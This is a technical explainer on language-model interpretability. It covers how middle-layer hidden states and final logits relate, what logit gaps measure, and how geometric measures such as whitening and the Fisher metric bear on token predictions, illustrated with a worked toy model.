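# Reading token predictions in a language model's middle layers, and how this differs from analysing its final logits

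## How a hidden state becomes a next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Its layers revise a set of vectors in turn, and the model converts one of those vectors into scores for the next token only after the last layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have found ways to compute scores from earlier layers too, and these do not always agree with the final ones. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page of university course notes, describes an example that Wendler and colleagues studied in 2024. When a model translates a French word into Chinese, the vectors in its middle layers tend to come out as English when decoded into words. If a middle layer seems to favour one token and the model outputs another, what can we learn from each?

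The English words read from the middle layers might show a real step in the translation. They might also be an artifact of the reading method, since the part of the model that turns vectors into scores was trained mostly on English text, or they might reflect information in the vectors that later layers never use. The Chinese output shows what the model predicted, but not how it got there. Interpreting the English words and the Chinese output requires knowing which vector each comes from and what arithmetic turns that vector into scores.

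### From text to hidden states

A token is the unit of text that a model handles: a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary $V$ of tokens, and its tokenizer replaces a text with a list of positions in that vocabulary. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use, the words "thanks for all the" become the list 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. For any such list $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the model supplies

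$$P(x_{n+1} = t \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. Longer texts come from repetition: a program picks a token, appends it to the list and runs the model again.

Inside the network every token position has its own vector of $d$ numbers. In the simplest design, this vector starts as the sum of two vectors that the model learned in training, one for the token and one for its place in the text:

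$$h_0 = E[x_i] + P[i]$$

Here $E$ is the embedding matrix, which has a row for each token, and $P$ is a similar table for positions. Each layer then produces a new vector at every position, and the vector after layer $\ell$ is that position's hidden state, $h_\ell$. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-2 Small as its test case. This model has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 120 hidden states in addition to the ten starting vectors. Larger models can have 96 layers or more. The model predicts the next token from the last position alone, so $h_\ell$ means the hidden state at that position unless labelled otherwise.

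### The residual stream

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads combine information from the current position with information from earlier ones, and its feed-forward network works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds a vector to it, so that with $a_k$ for the attention output of layer $k$ and $m_k$ for the feed-forward output,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

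Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The hidden state after a given layer is the value of the sum at that point. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this sum, and the last hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers added.

The formula doesn't guarantee that an early contribution survives to the end, because a later layer can add its negative. A vector that pushed towards one token halfway through the layers may therefore leave no trace in the last hidden state, even when the model is working normally. Elhage and colleagues claim only that information persists unless another layer deletes it, and they report hints that some attention heads and neurons do delete information. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*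 (2026) goes too far when it takes the additive structure to ensure that the stream preserves information.

The content of the stream also changes with depth. Jurafsky and Martin describe early hidden states as representing the current token and late ones as usually representing the following token, since training rewards the model for predicting the next token at its output. A middle hidden state is an intermediate step in the computation, so it may contain information that later layers use but that is not a candidate for the next token, such as a word's grammatical role or the subject of the sentence.

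Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. Layer 7, for example, computes $a_7$ and $m_7$ from the stream as it stands after layer 6, so a change in an early term usually changes the later terms too.

### From the last hidden state to probabilities

In the most common design, each part of a layer works on a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself carries the raw sum. That raw sum needs one more rescaling after the last layer, the final normalisation. The textbook version, LayerNorm, subtracts from each entry of the vector the mean $\mu$ of all its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each coordinate:

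$$N(h_L) = \gamma \odot \frac{h_L - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. As Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, notes, the Pythia family of research models has LayerNorm, while the Llama and Qwen models have a variant, RMSNorm. The variant skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

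LayerNorm removes one direction from the hidden state, so adding the same number to every entry of $h_L$ does not change the prediction. It also divides by $\sigma$, which depends on the whole vector, so doubling one layer's contribution does not simply double its share of the result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant for the input at hand. LayerNorm then becomes a fixed linear map plus an offset, which analysts can merge into the next matrix. Treating $\sigma$ as constant is only an approximation once someone changes the hidden state. Xu's main comparison, between two kinds of change to the last hidden state, uses this approximation. Xu then repeats the comparison with $\sigma$ free to vary, and the direction of the result stays the same.

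The next matrix is the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state. It is the same for every prompt. Multiplying it by the normalised state gives the whole list of scores at once:

$$z = W_U \, N(h_L)$$

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes a small model whose hidden state has 768 coordinates and whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so its unembedding matrix has about 38.6 million entries. Many authors write the matrix with tokens as columns instead of rows, which doesn't change the arithmetic. In many models, the unembedding matrix is the embedding matrix reused, which is called weight tying.

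Elhage and colleagues warn against taking the name "unembedding" to mean that this matrix undoes the embedding. In a model with no layers, a token's starting vector passes straight to the unembedding matrix, and the best the two matrices can do together is approximate which tokens tend to follow which. "Barack" should then yield a high score for "Obama". Even in this model, the scores are predictions about the next token rather than a description of what the vector contains.

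The score of a single token is its logit. If $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, its token direction, then

$$z_t = w_t \cdot N(h_L)$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It is large and positive when the normalised state points the same way as the token direction, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Some models also add a constant for each token. A logit has no unit and no upper or lower limit, and a token with a negative logit can still be predicted.

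The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v/\tau}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. Users can change the temperature $\tau$, which has no effect at its normal value of 1 and flattens the distribution at higher values. Xu points out that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction, because the common factor cancels. A logit of 4 therefore can't be converted into a probability without the other tokens' logits, which is why much of the analysis of final logits uses the difference between two of them.

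After the softmax, a program still has to choose a token. It can take the most probable token every time, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A token that a model "output" may therefore have been its most probable token or the result of one random draw. Only the full distribution gives a fair comparison with a middle layer, because a single sampled token can differ from the middle layer's top prediction even when the two distributions agree.

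Hidden states also hold information other than next-token scores. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced a common tool for finding it, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier $\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$ that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property they choose, such as a word's part of speech. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can recover the property from the state, but it does not show that the later layers use it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

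### A toy model

These steps are easier to follow in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the model has three layers, its only possible answers are Paris, Rome and France, and the prompt is "The capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower is". A person would probably find the country first and then its capital, so the network might also represent France along the way, even though France is the wrong answer.

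The hidden states have two coordinates. At the last position of the prompt they are

$$h_1 = (-1, 2), \qquad h_2 = (1, 2), \qquad h_3 = (4, 2)$$

The first of these already includes the starting vector. The stream is a running sum, so subtracting each state from the next gives what the later layers add. Layer 2 adds $(2, 0)$ and layer 3 adds $(3, 0)$, so the second coordinate does not change after layer 1.

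The toy model has no final normalisation to begin with, so $N(h_3)$ is just $h_3$. LayerNorm would in any case be useless in two dimensions. Once it has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, every vector with two unequal entries becomes either $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, and the differences between the hidden states mostly vanish. The final logits are then the dot products of the three token directions with $(4, 2)$:

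| Token | Token direction | Dot product with (4, 2) | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 × 4 + 0 × 2 | 4 |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 0 × 4 + 1 × 2 | 2 |
| France | (−1, 1) | −1 × 4 + 1 × 2 | −2 |

At temperature 1, the softmax gives Paris a probability of about 87.9%, Rome 11.9% and France 0.2%. Logits of 104, 102 and 98 would give the same probabilities. The model always outputs Paris under greedy decoding, but random sampling would produce Rome on roughly one run in eight.

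The numbers are invented, and using only two dimensions exaggerates how much changing one token's logit affects the others. The direction for France points partly away from the direction for Paris, so moving the hidden state in the Paris direction lowers the logit of France. Real models have far more dimensions, but some interference remains because 50,257 token directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 768 dimensions.

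### Two approaches

Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that decode the information in a model's representations and those that locate the inputs or components responsible for a particular prediction. Both kinds can be applied to token scores in the toy model. A researcher can decode an earlier hidden state, $(-1, 2)$ or $(1, 2)$, by converting it into scores for Paris, Rome and France. The model computes no such scores before its last layer, so the researcher has to choose the conversion rule, and a different rule may give a different top-scoring token. The researcher can also start from the model's own final scores of 4, 2 and −2 and work back through the stream to find which layers and components produced them.

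## What the gap between two final logits measures

The toy model's logits of 4 for Paris and 2 for Rome mean little separately, but their difference has a fixed meaning. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the logit gap is

$$\Delta_{a,b} = z_a - z_b$$

The softmax divides both tokens' exponentials by the same sum, so the sum cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. At temperature 1,

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{e^{z_a} / \sum_v e^{z_v}}{e^{z_b} / \sum_v e^{z_v}} = e^{z_a - z_b}, \qquad \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = \Delta_{a,b}$$

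The logit gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The logit for Paris is 2 higher than the logit for Rome, and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so Paris is about 7.4 times as likely as Rome. This agrees with their probabilities of 87.9% and 11.9%. A gap of zero means the tokens are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit changes each logit but not the gap between any two, since $(z_a + c) - (z_b + c) = z_a - z_b$. Because a single logit can shift in this way, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it a somewhat unprincipled measure, although they find that it tends to work in practice. Multiplying every logit by a constant changes both the gap and the predicted probabilities. Doubling the toy logits, which has the same effect as halving the temperature,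 raises the odds for Paris over Rome from 7.4:1 to about 55:1.

The gap also has a direct link to training. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_t$ for the token $t$ that comes next in the text. Written out in logits, it is

$$-\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}$$

The last term is the same whichever token is correct. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) use this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to show that the difference between two tokens' losses equals their logit gap. In the toy model, the loss would be 0.129 if the next token were Paris and 2.129 if it were Rome, and the difference is again 2.

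### Variants of the gap

The simplest version compares two tokens that the researcher chooses in advance. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and subtract the logit of Rome from that of Paris. Rome is the correct answer to a matching prompt about the Colosseum, so the gap measures how well the model distinguishes the two landmarks.

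The margin is the top token's logit minus the runner-up's. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so it is never negative and can't show whether the model is right. In *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a signed version, the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor, which is negative whenever the model prefers another token. They compared ordinary Qwen3 models with versions they had converted to apply each layer's computation several times. The converted versions had a higher average signed margin on all eight scientific tasks at both model sizes. Fan and colleagues describe the signed margin as a preference between tokens given the preceding text, not as calibrated confidence, and a model with a large margin can still be wrong often.

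Datta and colleagues studied models that count letters in words, and they subtracted the average of several rivals:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in T} z_t$$

Here $T$ contains the $N$ most probable wrong tokens, and they set $N$ to 2. The candidate answers were nearly always 1, 2 and 3, so the formula usually gave the correct digit's logit minus the mean logit of the other two. They read a positive value as a preference for the correct token over its alternatives, but it shows only that the correct token's logit is above the alternatives' average. If the correct digit has a logit of 3 and its rivals have 4 and 0, the formula gives +1 even though the model outputs the wrong digit.

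They also measured a probability gap, which is the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the correct one. We can see how far these quantities can diverge by adding a fourth token to the toy model, "the", with token direction (2, 0). Its logit is 8, and the other three logits don't change.

| Quantity, with Paris as the correct answer | Without "the" | With "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris minus Rome | 2 | 2 |
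| Margin | 2 | 4 |
| Paris minus its strongest competitor | 2 | −4 |
| Paris minus the mean of its two strongest rivals | 4 | −1 |
| Probability gap | 0 | 0.96 |
| Probability of Paris | 87.9% | 1.8% |

The new token, "the", takes 98% of the probability, but the odds between Paris and Rome are still 7.4 to 1. The margin between the top two logits doubles, but it now compares "the" with Paris. A researcher testing whether the model can tell France's capital from Italy's needs the Paris logit minus the Rome logit, while one predicting what the model will write next needs the probabilities.

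Probabilities also have drawbacks as a measure of what a part of the model contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda found that probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer when that answer is already unlikely. In one of their experiments, the correct answer had an average probability of only 0.03 before they intervened, so such a component could lower that average by at most 0.03. Their test missed one of these components when they used probability but found it when they used the logit gap. They generally recommend the logit gap, partly because it cancels any contribution that raises both candidates' logits equally.

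### What the gap leaves out

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the gap can grow because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, and the gap alone doesn't show which. For example, if a model strongly prefers the wrong answer, random damage that makes its probabilities more even will move the gap towards the right answer, even though the model has no new information about it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also checking the two answers separately. Log-probabilities suit this check better, since raw logits have an arbitrary baseline.

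Logit gaps are harder to use when answers are longer than one token. If a tokenizer splits "New York" and "New Delhi" into two tokens each, both answers start with the same token, so the gap at the first step is zero. A researcher can compare the whole answers by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens, but the difference between the totals is generally not a plain difference of logits. Once the answers diverge, the model reads a different text for each, so the softmax sums for later tokens no longer cancel.

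Synonyms can make the gap favour the less probable answer. If the logits are 3 for "film", 3 for "movie" and 3.5 for "book", the gap between "film" and "book" is −0.5, which favours "book", but "film" and "movie" together are about 1.2 times as probable as "book". The researcher therefore has to decide which tokens count as the same answer before computing the gap.

The gap also doesn't show how the model computed the scores. In the toy model, a last hidden state of (10, 8) would give the same gap between Paris and Rome as (4, 2), and the layers could reach either state in many ways.

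### The indirect-object task

Much of the logit gap's present use stems from a study of a single grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural continuation is Mary, the indirect object, so the model has to choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random places, objects and names. Every name was a single token, which avoids the problem of answers that span several tokens.

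"Interpretability in the Wild" measured GPT-2 small's performance as the logit of the indirect object (the right name) minus the logit of the subject (the wrong one). Over 100,000 examples the average gap was 3.56, which corresponds to typical odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%. Much of the remaining probability must have gone to tokens other than the two names, since the wrong name was so rarely ahead.

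*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. The accuracy may be lower because the right name needed a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, not just one other name, although differences between the prompts could also contribute.

When Wang and colleagues altered the prompts, the gap and the probability again changed differently. An extra sentence that mentioned the subject once more hardly moved the average gap, from 3.55 to 3.64, but raised the right name's average probability from 49% to 59%. An extra mention of the indirect object reduced the average gap to 1.23 and the probability to 36%, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. An average gap of 1.23 still favours the right name by about 3.4 to 1, so the average alone does not show how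 often the model failed.

Wang and colleagues also used the average gap to evaluate their account of which attention heads perform the task, and those heads alone preserved 87% of the gap. Zhang and Nanda later scaled the gap as the 2022 study did, and Datta and colleagues cite that study as a source for their own version of the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, but they trust the logit gap most when the measures disagree.

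The gap is well suited to this task because subtraction removes effects shared by both names. Any part of the model that predicts a name in general will raise the logits for Mary and John together, and that increase cancels out. This also limits the result, because a model could score well without predicting that a name should come next.

### Rank-ordered logits

The indirect-object study used the final gap as a starting point for work on the model's interior. Other research stops at the final logits. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, ignored which token each logit belongs to and sorted the logits from highest to lowest. With $z_{(r)}$ for the logit at rank $r$, they found that

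$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the height of the line, and $\alpha$, the spectral slope, sets how quickly the logits fall. Adding a constant to every logit changes only $\mu$. The formula also predicts that the logit at rank $r$ exceeds the one at rank $s$ by $\alpha \log(s/r)$. With a slope of 1.5, the top token's logit should exceed the second's by about 1.04, which corresponds to odds of 2.8 to 1. This is a rough guide at best, because the researchers fitted each line to the top 2,000 logits, and the first two have little influence on the fit.

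Across ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, tested on ten books, the line fitted closely, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But sorting any list of numbers produces a smooth decline, and the same procedure applied to random numbers gave an $R^2$ of about 0.99 for Gaussian samples, 0.97 for exponential, 0.92 for lognormal and 0.75 for uniform. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything.

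Narashiman and colleagues emphasise the slope instead. The slope was between 1.41 and 1.70 in the trained models, compared with about 0.2 in Pythia models before training and 0.3 for Gaussian samples. But the slope alone cannot distinguish a learned pattern from a wider spread of logits. Multiplying every number in a list by five multiplies the slope by five and leaves the fit unchanged, so Gaussian samples with five times the spread would have a slope of about 1.5.

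The training record is better evidence. At step 64 the fit had dropped to 0.68 in the smaller Pythia model and 0.81 in the larger one, and by step 512 it had returned to about 0.99 in both, with slopes above 1.1. Rescaling alone could not have caused that dip, so training must have changed the shape of the list.

Steeper slopes were weakly associated with more confident and somewhat better predictions. The slope's correlation was −0.33 with entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and +0.11 with the probability of the token that actually came next. The line was more useful for compressing the output. Keeping the top 500 logits exactly and filling in the rest from the line gave a distribution very close to the original, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.008, where zero means identical. The line restores the sorted probabilities but not which tokens they belong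 to.

### A ratio instead of a gap

A practical use of final logits comes from speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. Under greedy decoding, the target rejects any draft token that isn't its own first choice, and everything drafted after that token is lost. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, argue that this is wasteful when the target barely prefers its first choice. Their method also accepts the target's second choice if

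$$\frac{z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}} > 0.9$$

In one example, the target's top two candidates are "nice" and "lovely". The ratio is 0.911, so the method accepts "lovely". For "walk" and "work", the ratio is 0.728, and the method rejects "work".

Song and colleagues chose a ratio because the softmax depends exponentially on the difference between logits. They argue that probabilities exaggerate the model's confidence when logits are large. Their rule is equivalent to requiring the margin between the top two logits to be less than a tenth of the top logit, so it allows a wider margin when the top logit is higher. With a top logit of 10, the runner-up can trail by up to 1, which corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1. With a top logit of 30, it can trail by up to 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. The method can therefore treat two tokens as nearly tied even when the model gives one a much higher probability than the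 other.

The ratio also changes when the same constant is added to every logit, whereas the gap does not. Logits of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 0.5, but adding 100 to every logit raises it to 0.98, so the rule would reject the runner-up in the first case and accept it in the second even though the probabilities are identical. Song and colleagues count it as an advantage that the ratio stays the same when every logit is multiplied by a constant, but such multiplication changes the probabilities. The ratio also makes sense only when the logits are positive, which they found was consistently true of the top candidates in their target models.

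Despite these objections to what the ratio means, it could still work as a rule of thumb, because nobody adds constants to a model's logits while it is running. With the 0.9 threshold, MARS generated text 3.74 times as fast as ordinary decoding on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, compared with 3.12 times for EAGLE-3, the strongest existing method in the comparison. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the speedups were 4.76 and 4.40 times. MARS doesn't preserve the target's output distribution exactly, and the loss in quality varied. On a Chinese-to-English translation test, Qwen3-8B's score was almost unchanged, at 29.67 against 29.71, while Vicuna's fell from 22.62 to 21.50. The speed gains support relaxing the check when the top two logits are close. Supporting a ratio in particular would require comparing it with a fixed limit on the gap, set so that both rules accept equally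 many draft tokens.

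## How directions and distances in the hidden state fix the logit gap

Since each logit is a dot product with the normalised last hidden state, every logit gap has a geometric meaning. Write $x = N(h_L)$ for the normalised state and $c_t$ for the constant that some models add to the logit of token $t$. Subtracting one logit from another gives

$$\Delta_{a,b} = (w_a - w_b) \cdot x + (c_a - c_b)$$

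The logit gap between tokens $a$ and $b$ depends on the hidden state $x$ only through its dot product with $w_a - w_b$, the difference between the two token directions. This relationship links the two approaches, because the last hidden state's position along $w_a - w_b$ determines the gap in the final logits. In GPT-2 Small, where $x$ has 768 coordinates, it can move in 767 independent directions without changing the gap between two given tokens.

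### The boundary between two tokens

The points at which two tokens have a gap of zero form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. Token $a$ has the higher logit on one side and token $b$ on the other. The distance from $x$ to this boundary is the gap divided by the length of the difference vector:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|\Delta_{a,b}|}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert}$$

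In the toy model, the direction for Paris minus the direction for Rome is $(1, -1)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. Its dot product with the state $(4, 2)$ is the logit gap of 2. The boundary between the two predictions is the line where both coordinates are equal. The state lies $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, from this line, and the nearest point on it is $(3, 3)$. The state $(10, 8)$ has the same gap because it differs from $(4, 2)$ by $(6, 6)$, which is parallel to the line.

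A token's rivals can rank differently by logit gap than by distance to the boundary, since each pair of tokens has its own difference vector. Suppose the toy vocabulary again includes "the", with direction $(2, 0)$ and a logit of 8. The runner-up is Paris, with a gap of 4 and a boundary 4 units away. Rome has a larger gap of 6, but its boundary with "the" is only 2.68 units away. Moving the state to $(1.6, 3.2)$ gives "the" and Rome equal logits of 3.2, while Paris has 1.6. The margin over the runner-up is therefore not enough to determine how small a change would alter the output, or which token would replace the current one.

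### Token regions

Together, the boundaries divide the space into regions, each with a different token that has the highest logit. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) describes such regions, for any classifier with a linear output layer, as Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a point contains everything closer to that point than to any other point on a given list. If token regions were Voronoi cells, the model's top token would be the one whose direction is nearest to $x$.

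Expanding the squared distance shows when this is true:

$$w_t \cdot x + c_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - w_t \rVert^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_t \rVert^2 + c_t\right)$$

The first term is the same for every token. The token with the nearest direction is guaranteed to have the highest logit only if the last bracket is also the same for every token. This is the case when all directions have equal length and the model adds no constants. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) includes the equal-length condition in the derivation but omits it from the formal definition of the regions.

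The toy model doesn't meet the condition, because the direction for France, $(-1, 1)$, is longer than the other two. At $x = (-0.25, 2)$, the nearest direction is Rome's, at a distance of 1.03, compared with 1.25 for France's. But France has the higher logit, 2.25 compared with 2 for Rome, so the model outputs France.

Unequal lengths can also leave a token with no region. If we add Lyon to the original three tokens with direction $(0, 2/3)$, the average of their directions, its logit is always the average of theirs. Lyon's logit can therefore never be the highest, even when the state equals Lyon's direction. A nearest-neighbour map would give Lyon the area around that point.

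Real token directions differ in length. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, subtract the average direction from each one and scale the results to equal length when they look for the tokens most associated with an attention head. They found that rescaling reduces the scores of less interpretable tokens, which it could not do selectively if the lengths were already equal. With unequal lengths, the regions still have flat sides, but the nearest direction only roughly predicts the output.

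### The change-of-basis objection

There is a more basic objection to distances and angles. Multiply every normalised state by an invertible matrix $A$ and every token direction by the transpose of its inverse. The two changes cancel in the dot product:

$$(A^{-\top} w_t) \cdot (A x) = w_t^\top A^{-1} A x = w_t \cdot x$$

All the logits stay the same, so no experiment on the model's outputs could distinguish the old coordinates from the new ones. In the toy model, $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ doubles the first coordinate of the state and halves the first coordinate of every token direction.

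| Quantity | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised state | (4, 2) | (8, 2) |
| Direction for Paris | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Direction for Rome | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Paris–Rome gap | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of Paris | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Distance to the Paris–Rome boundary | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| Angle between Paris and France | 135° | 117° |

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from the same argument that ordinary Euclidean geometry has no special standing inside a trained network. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the rule that a measured quantity belongs to the parameters rather than the model if it changes under a change of parameters that preserves everything the model computes. Yamagiwa and colleagues find the same problem outside hidden states, in a score that Elhage and colleagues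 proposed for how strongly two attention heads interact. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between the heads' weights preserves their combined computation but typically changes the score.

The strength of the objection depends on which vector the analyst measures, and Yao and colleagues stress that the permitted changes differ across a network. A model without weight tying permits the stretch in the table, because halving one column of the unembedding matrix offsets a doubling of the final normalisation's gain for the matching coordinate. The raw hidden state permits fewer changes, because an arbitrary stretch would change the divisor in RMSNorm and therefore the logits. Once the analyst has merged the gain into the token directions, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling pass through RMSNorm harmlessly, and none of these changes an angle.

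Training may also favour some coordinates over others. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, agrees that accurate prediction alone doesn't determine the coordinate system, but proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the distance between two token directions bounds from above and below how different the tokens' contexts are. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the rank correlation between this distance and the difference in contexts was 0.79. The constants in the bounds depend on the model, so badly stretched coordinates would make the bounds loose.

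Even a fixed measure of distance between hidden states may be the wrong one, because two moves of equal length can have very different effects on the prediction. Two proposed measures are meant to account for the token directions or the prediction itself.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked what angles and projections should mean in a language model. They proposed an inner product, a generalised dot product, under which two concepts have directions at right angles whenever the concepts are causally separable, meaning that each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are an example: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Their concrete version of this causal inner product is

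$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(w_t)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token directions across the vocabulary. It weights every token equally, however rare, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent method, whitening, which multiplies each token direction by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then uses ordinary dot products. To keep the logits the same, the hidden state must be multiplied by the inverse, $\Sigma^{1/2}$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives both transformations.

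Whitening resolves the change-of-basis objection, because $\Sigma$ changes along with the coordinates. In the toy model, the whitened distance to the Paris–Rome boundary is 0.82 in both columns of the table above.

Evidence that this way of measuring distances and angles reflects meaning is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to token directions. This type of network breaks each vector down into a small number of learned features. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. This result supports whitening token directions before applying a sparse autoencoder, but it doesn't test whether right angles correspond to causal separability.

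*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the right angles appear practically everywhere, including places where they should not. High dimension alone explains some of this. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, close to the zero of a right angle. Whitening can also create regularity by itself. In the toy model it places Paris, Rome and France at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and it would do the same to any three tokens whose directions don't lie on one line. Real vocabularies are too large for whitening to space all tokens this evenly, but *When Language Representations Interact* treats an inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are roughly separable. That inference needs to be checked against concepts that are clearly not separable.

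### The Fisher metric

The Fisher metric measures a move by its effect on the predicted probabilities. For a model with a softmax output, Mabrok derives it as

$$G = W_U^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right) W_U$$

Here $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared length of a small step $s$ in the normalised state is $s^\top G s$. Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of tokens:

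$$s^\top G s = \sum_{a<b} p_a\, p_b \left((w_a - w_b) \cdot s\right)^2$$

Each bracket is the change in one logit gap caused by the step. The Fisher length therefore depends only on changes in logit gaps, and a pair of tokens has a large influence only when both are likely. Logit gaps don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so the Fisher length doesn't either.

At the toy model's last hidden state, the steps $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same Euclidean length. The step $(1, 1)$ runs parallel to the Paris–Rome boundary and affects only the unlikely token France, so its squared Fisher length is 0.0022. The step $(1, -1)$ increases the gap between the two likely tokens, and its squared Fisher length is 0.436, about 200 times as large.

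Half the squared Fisher length approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses this approximation to penalise steering, which means adding a vector to hidden states to change what a model writes. A steering vector that raises every logit equally receives no penalty, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper also warns that the approximation is local and can be too high or too low. For example, moving the toy state by $(-1, 1)$, exactly to the Paris–Rome boundary, gives a KL divergence of 0.344, and the opposite move gives 0.134. The Fisher formula gives 0.218 for both.

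Under both the causal inner product and the Fisher metric, the squared length of a step in the hidden state is the variance of the logit changes it causes. The causal inner product, which measures length in whitened coordinates, counts all tokens equally, so a given step has the same length for every prompt. The Fisher metric weights each token by its current probability, so the length of the same step varies from state to state. Mabrok notes that when one token has nearly all the probability, every small step has a Fisher length near zero, even between states that differ in meaning.

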